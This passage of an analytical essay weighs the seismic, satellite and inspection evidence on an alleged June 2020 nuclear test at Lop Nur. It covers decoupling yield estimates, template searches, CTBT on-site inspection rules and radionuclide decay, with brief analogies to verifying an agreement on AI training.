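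The size of the event settles very little. Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tons, if the source was an explosion in firm contact with rock. Decoupling in a hard-rock cavity, which would weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, would raise that to between 60 and 600 tons, and decoupling in salt could raise it to about a kiloton. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, gave Brumfiel slightly higher figures of perhaps tens of tons without a cavity and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with one. Rodgers and Bermudez call the site geologically suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But China carried out its known tests there in granite and other rock, according to Liang, and a sealed cavity in salt needs a thick underground layer, which salt on a lake bed doesn't provide. The hard-rock factor therefore seems the better guess.

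Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have used another part of the site, or tested in those tunnels without leaving visible traces. A large cavity takes a long time to dig, so images from three months before the alleged test might show nothing even if the accusation is true.

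Kitov searched the network's data for other small events that the Vienna data centre might have missed. Kitov used waveform cross-correlation, which takes the recording of a known event as a template for detecting weaker signals with a similar shape. With 76 templates, Kitov searched data from 21 to 23 June for events in a region of roughly 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nur. The search produced 30 events, while the data centre's reviewed list had one. The listed event, of magnitude 3.9, came 80 minutes after the disputed signals, too late to have masked them.

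Twenty of the 30 events occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which is afternoon and evening in China, and Kitov infers that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The disputed signals occurred during the same hours. Mine blasts can also produce strong P waves, so even if the Kazakh recording does show an explosion, Yeaw's argument doesn't rule out an ordinary industrial one.

The search has limits. An algorithm assembled the 30 events, no analyst had reviewed them, and Kitov doesn't say whether any of them matches the signals at 09:18. The templates come from events since 2003, but China's last acknowledged test was in 1996. Templates made from recordings of China's acknowledged tests might work better. Liang cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who think templates from a known test site could reveal explosions there of a few tons or less.

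Kitov's count of ten a day, or about 3,650 a year, does show how common such small events are. Even at the 6.3 percent false-alarm rate that the Mount St. Helens study reached with a dense network, natural events in the region would produce up to about 230 explosion-like signals a year. An analyst looking for a signal on a particular date would have a fair chance of finding one within a day or two of it.

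The same count suggests that a tester would have to wait for a chance to mask an explosion. If the events were spread evenly over the region, about three a day would fall within 250 km of a given point. If each provided cover for 100 seconds on either side, the tester would have about 11 minutes of cover a day. The tester would need to keep the bomb ready and react within a minute or two.

Since February, opinion has mostly depended on how far people trust American intelligence. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that US assessments dating from the Biden administration have met no objection from authorised members of Congress, which suggests that the underlying evidence is strong. It also thinks analysts could have mistaken a large conventional explosion, or a permitted experiment without a chain reaction, for a nuclear test. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a German analysis,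 finds the seismic evidence inconclusive but urges Berlin to take the possibility of a violation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing explanation. According to UNITED24 Media, the Washington Post reported in March that US agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests. None of this adds public evidence about 22 June, and the existing public evidence is not enough to establish whether China broke the treaty.

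On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026) reports that the explosives carried radioactive tracers. A series of experiments in the same tunnel compares explosions in firm contact with the rock, partly decoupled and fully decoupled. The results should help more with future disputed events than with this one.

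### What would settle a case like this

Stations across Central Asia and as far away as Alaska recorded a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur on 27 February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves resembled those of the region's earlier earthquakes more than those of China's old tests. The event was about two magnitude units larger than the one in 2020, so its waves were around 100 times stronger. Analysts could have narrowed down what the smaller event was if China had released recordings from its closer stations.

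Only radioactive material could have shown that an explosion was nuclear, and no one has announced finding any from the June 2020 event. A well-sealed test might release none that reaches the treaty's detectors, and inspectors would then have to look for it at the site.

The treaty provides for this in stages. A state can first ask another to explain a suspicious event, directly or through the organisation. States can also give notice of chemical explosions of 300 tons or more, so that nobody mistakes them for tests. If doubts remain, a state can request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve. Inspectors may then search up to 1,000 square kilometres, an area no more than 50 km across in any direction. A single inspection could not have covered both of the locations that the CTBTO published, so the accuser would have had to choose one. The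 organisation collects and analyses the data, but the member states make the final judgement on what an event was.

None of these procedures is available yet, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty, including China and the United States, have not done so. The organisation has certified 307 of its planned 337 monitoring facilities, so it can detect a suspicious signal, but it can't send anyone to investigate. CTBTO staff are still preparing for inspections, and in November 2025 the organisation announced that Namibia would host a large field exercise in 2026. An agreement on AI training could end up in the same position if its sensors were installed first and the right to inspect depended on later ratifications.

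An inspection now would also come too late for the best evidence. Inspectors would look for gases such as xenon-133, which has a half-life of five days, and argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. Argon-37 went through nearly 60 half-lives between June 2020 and the accusation in February 2026, so none would be left. Longer-lived debris would remain in the cavity, but inspectors would have to know where to drill. A banned training run could leave a more durable trace, because hashes from a network tap don't decay, and the verifier could still ask the operator for the original data years later.
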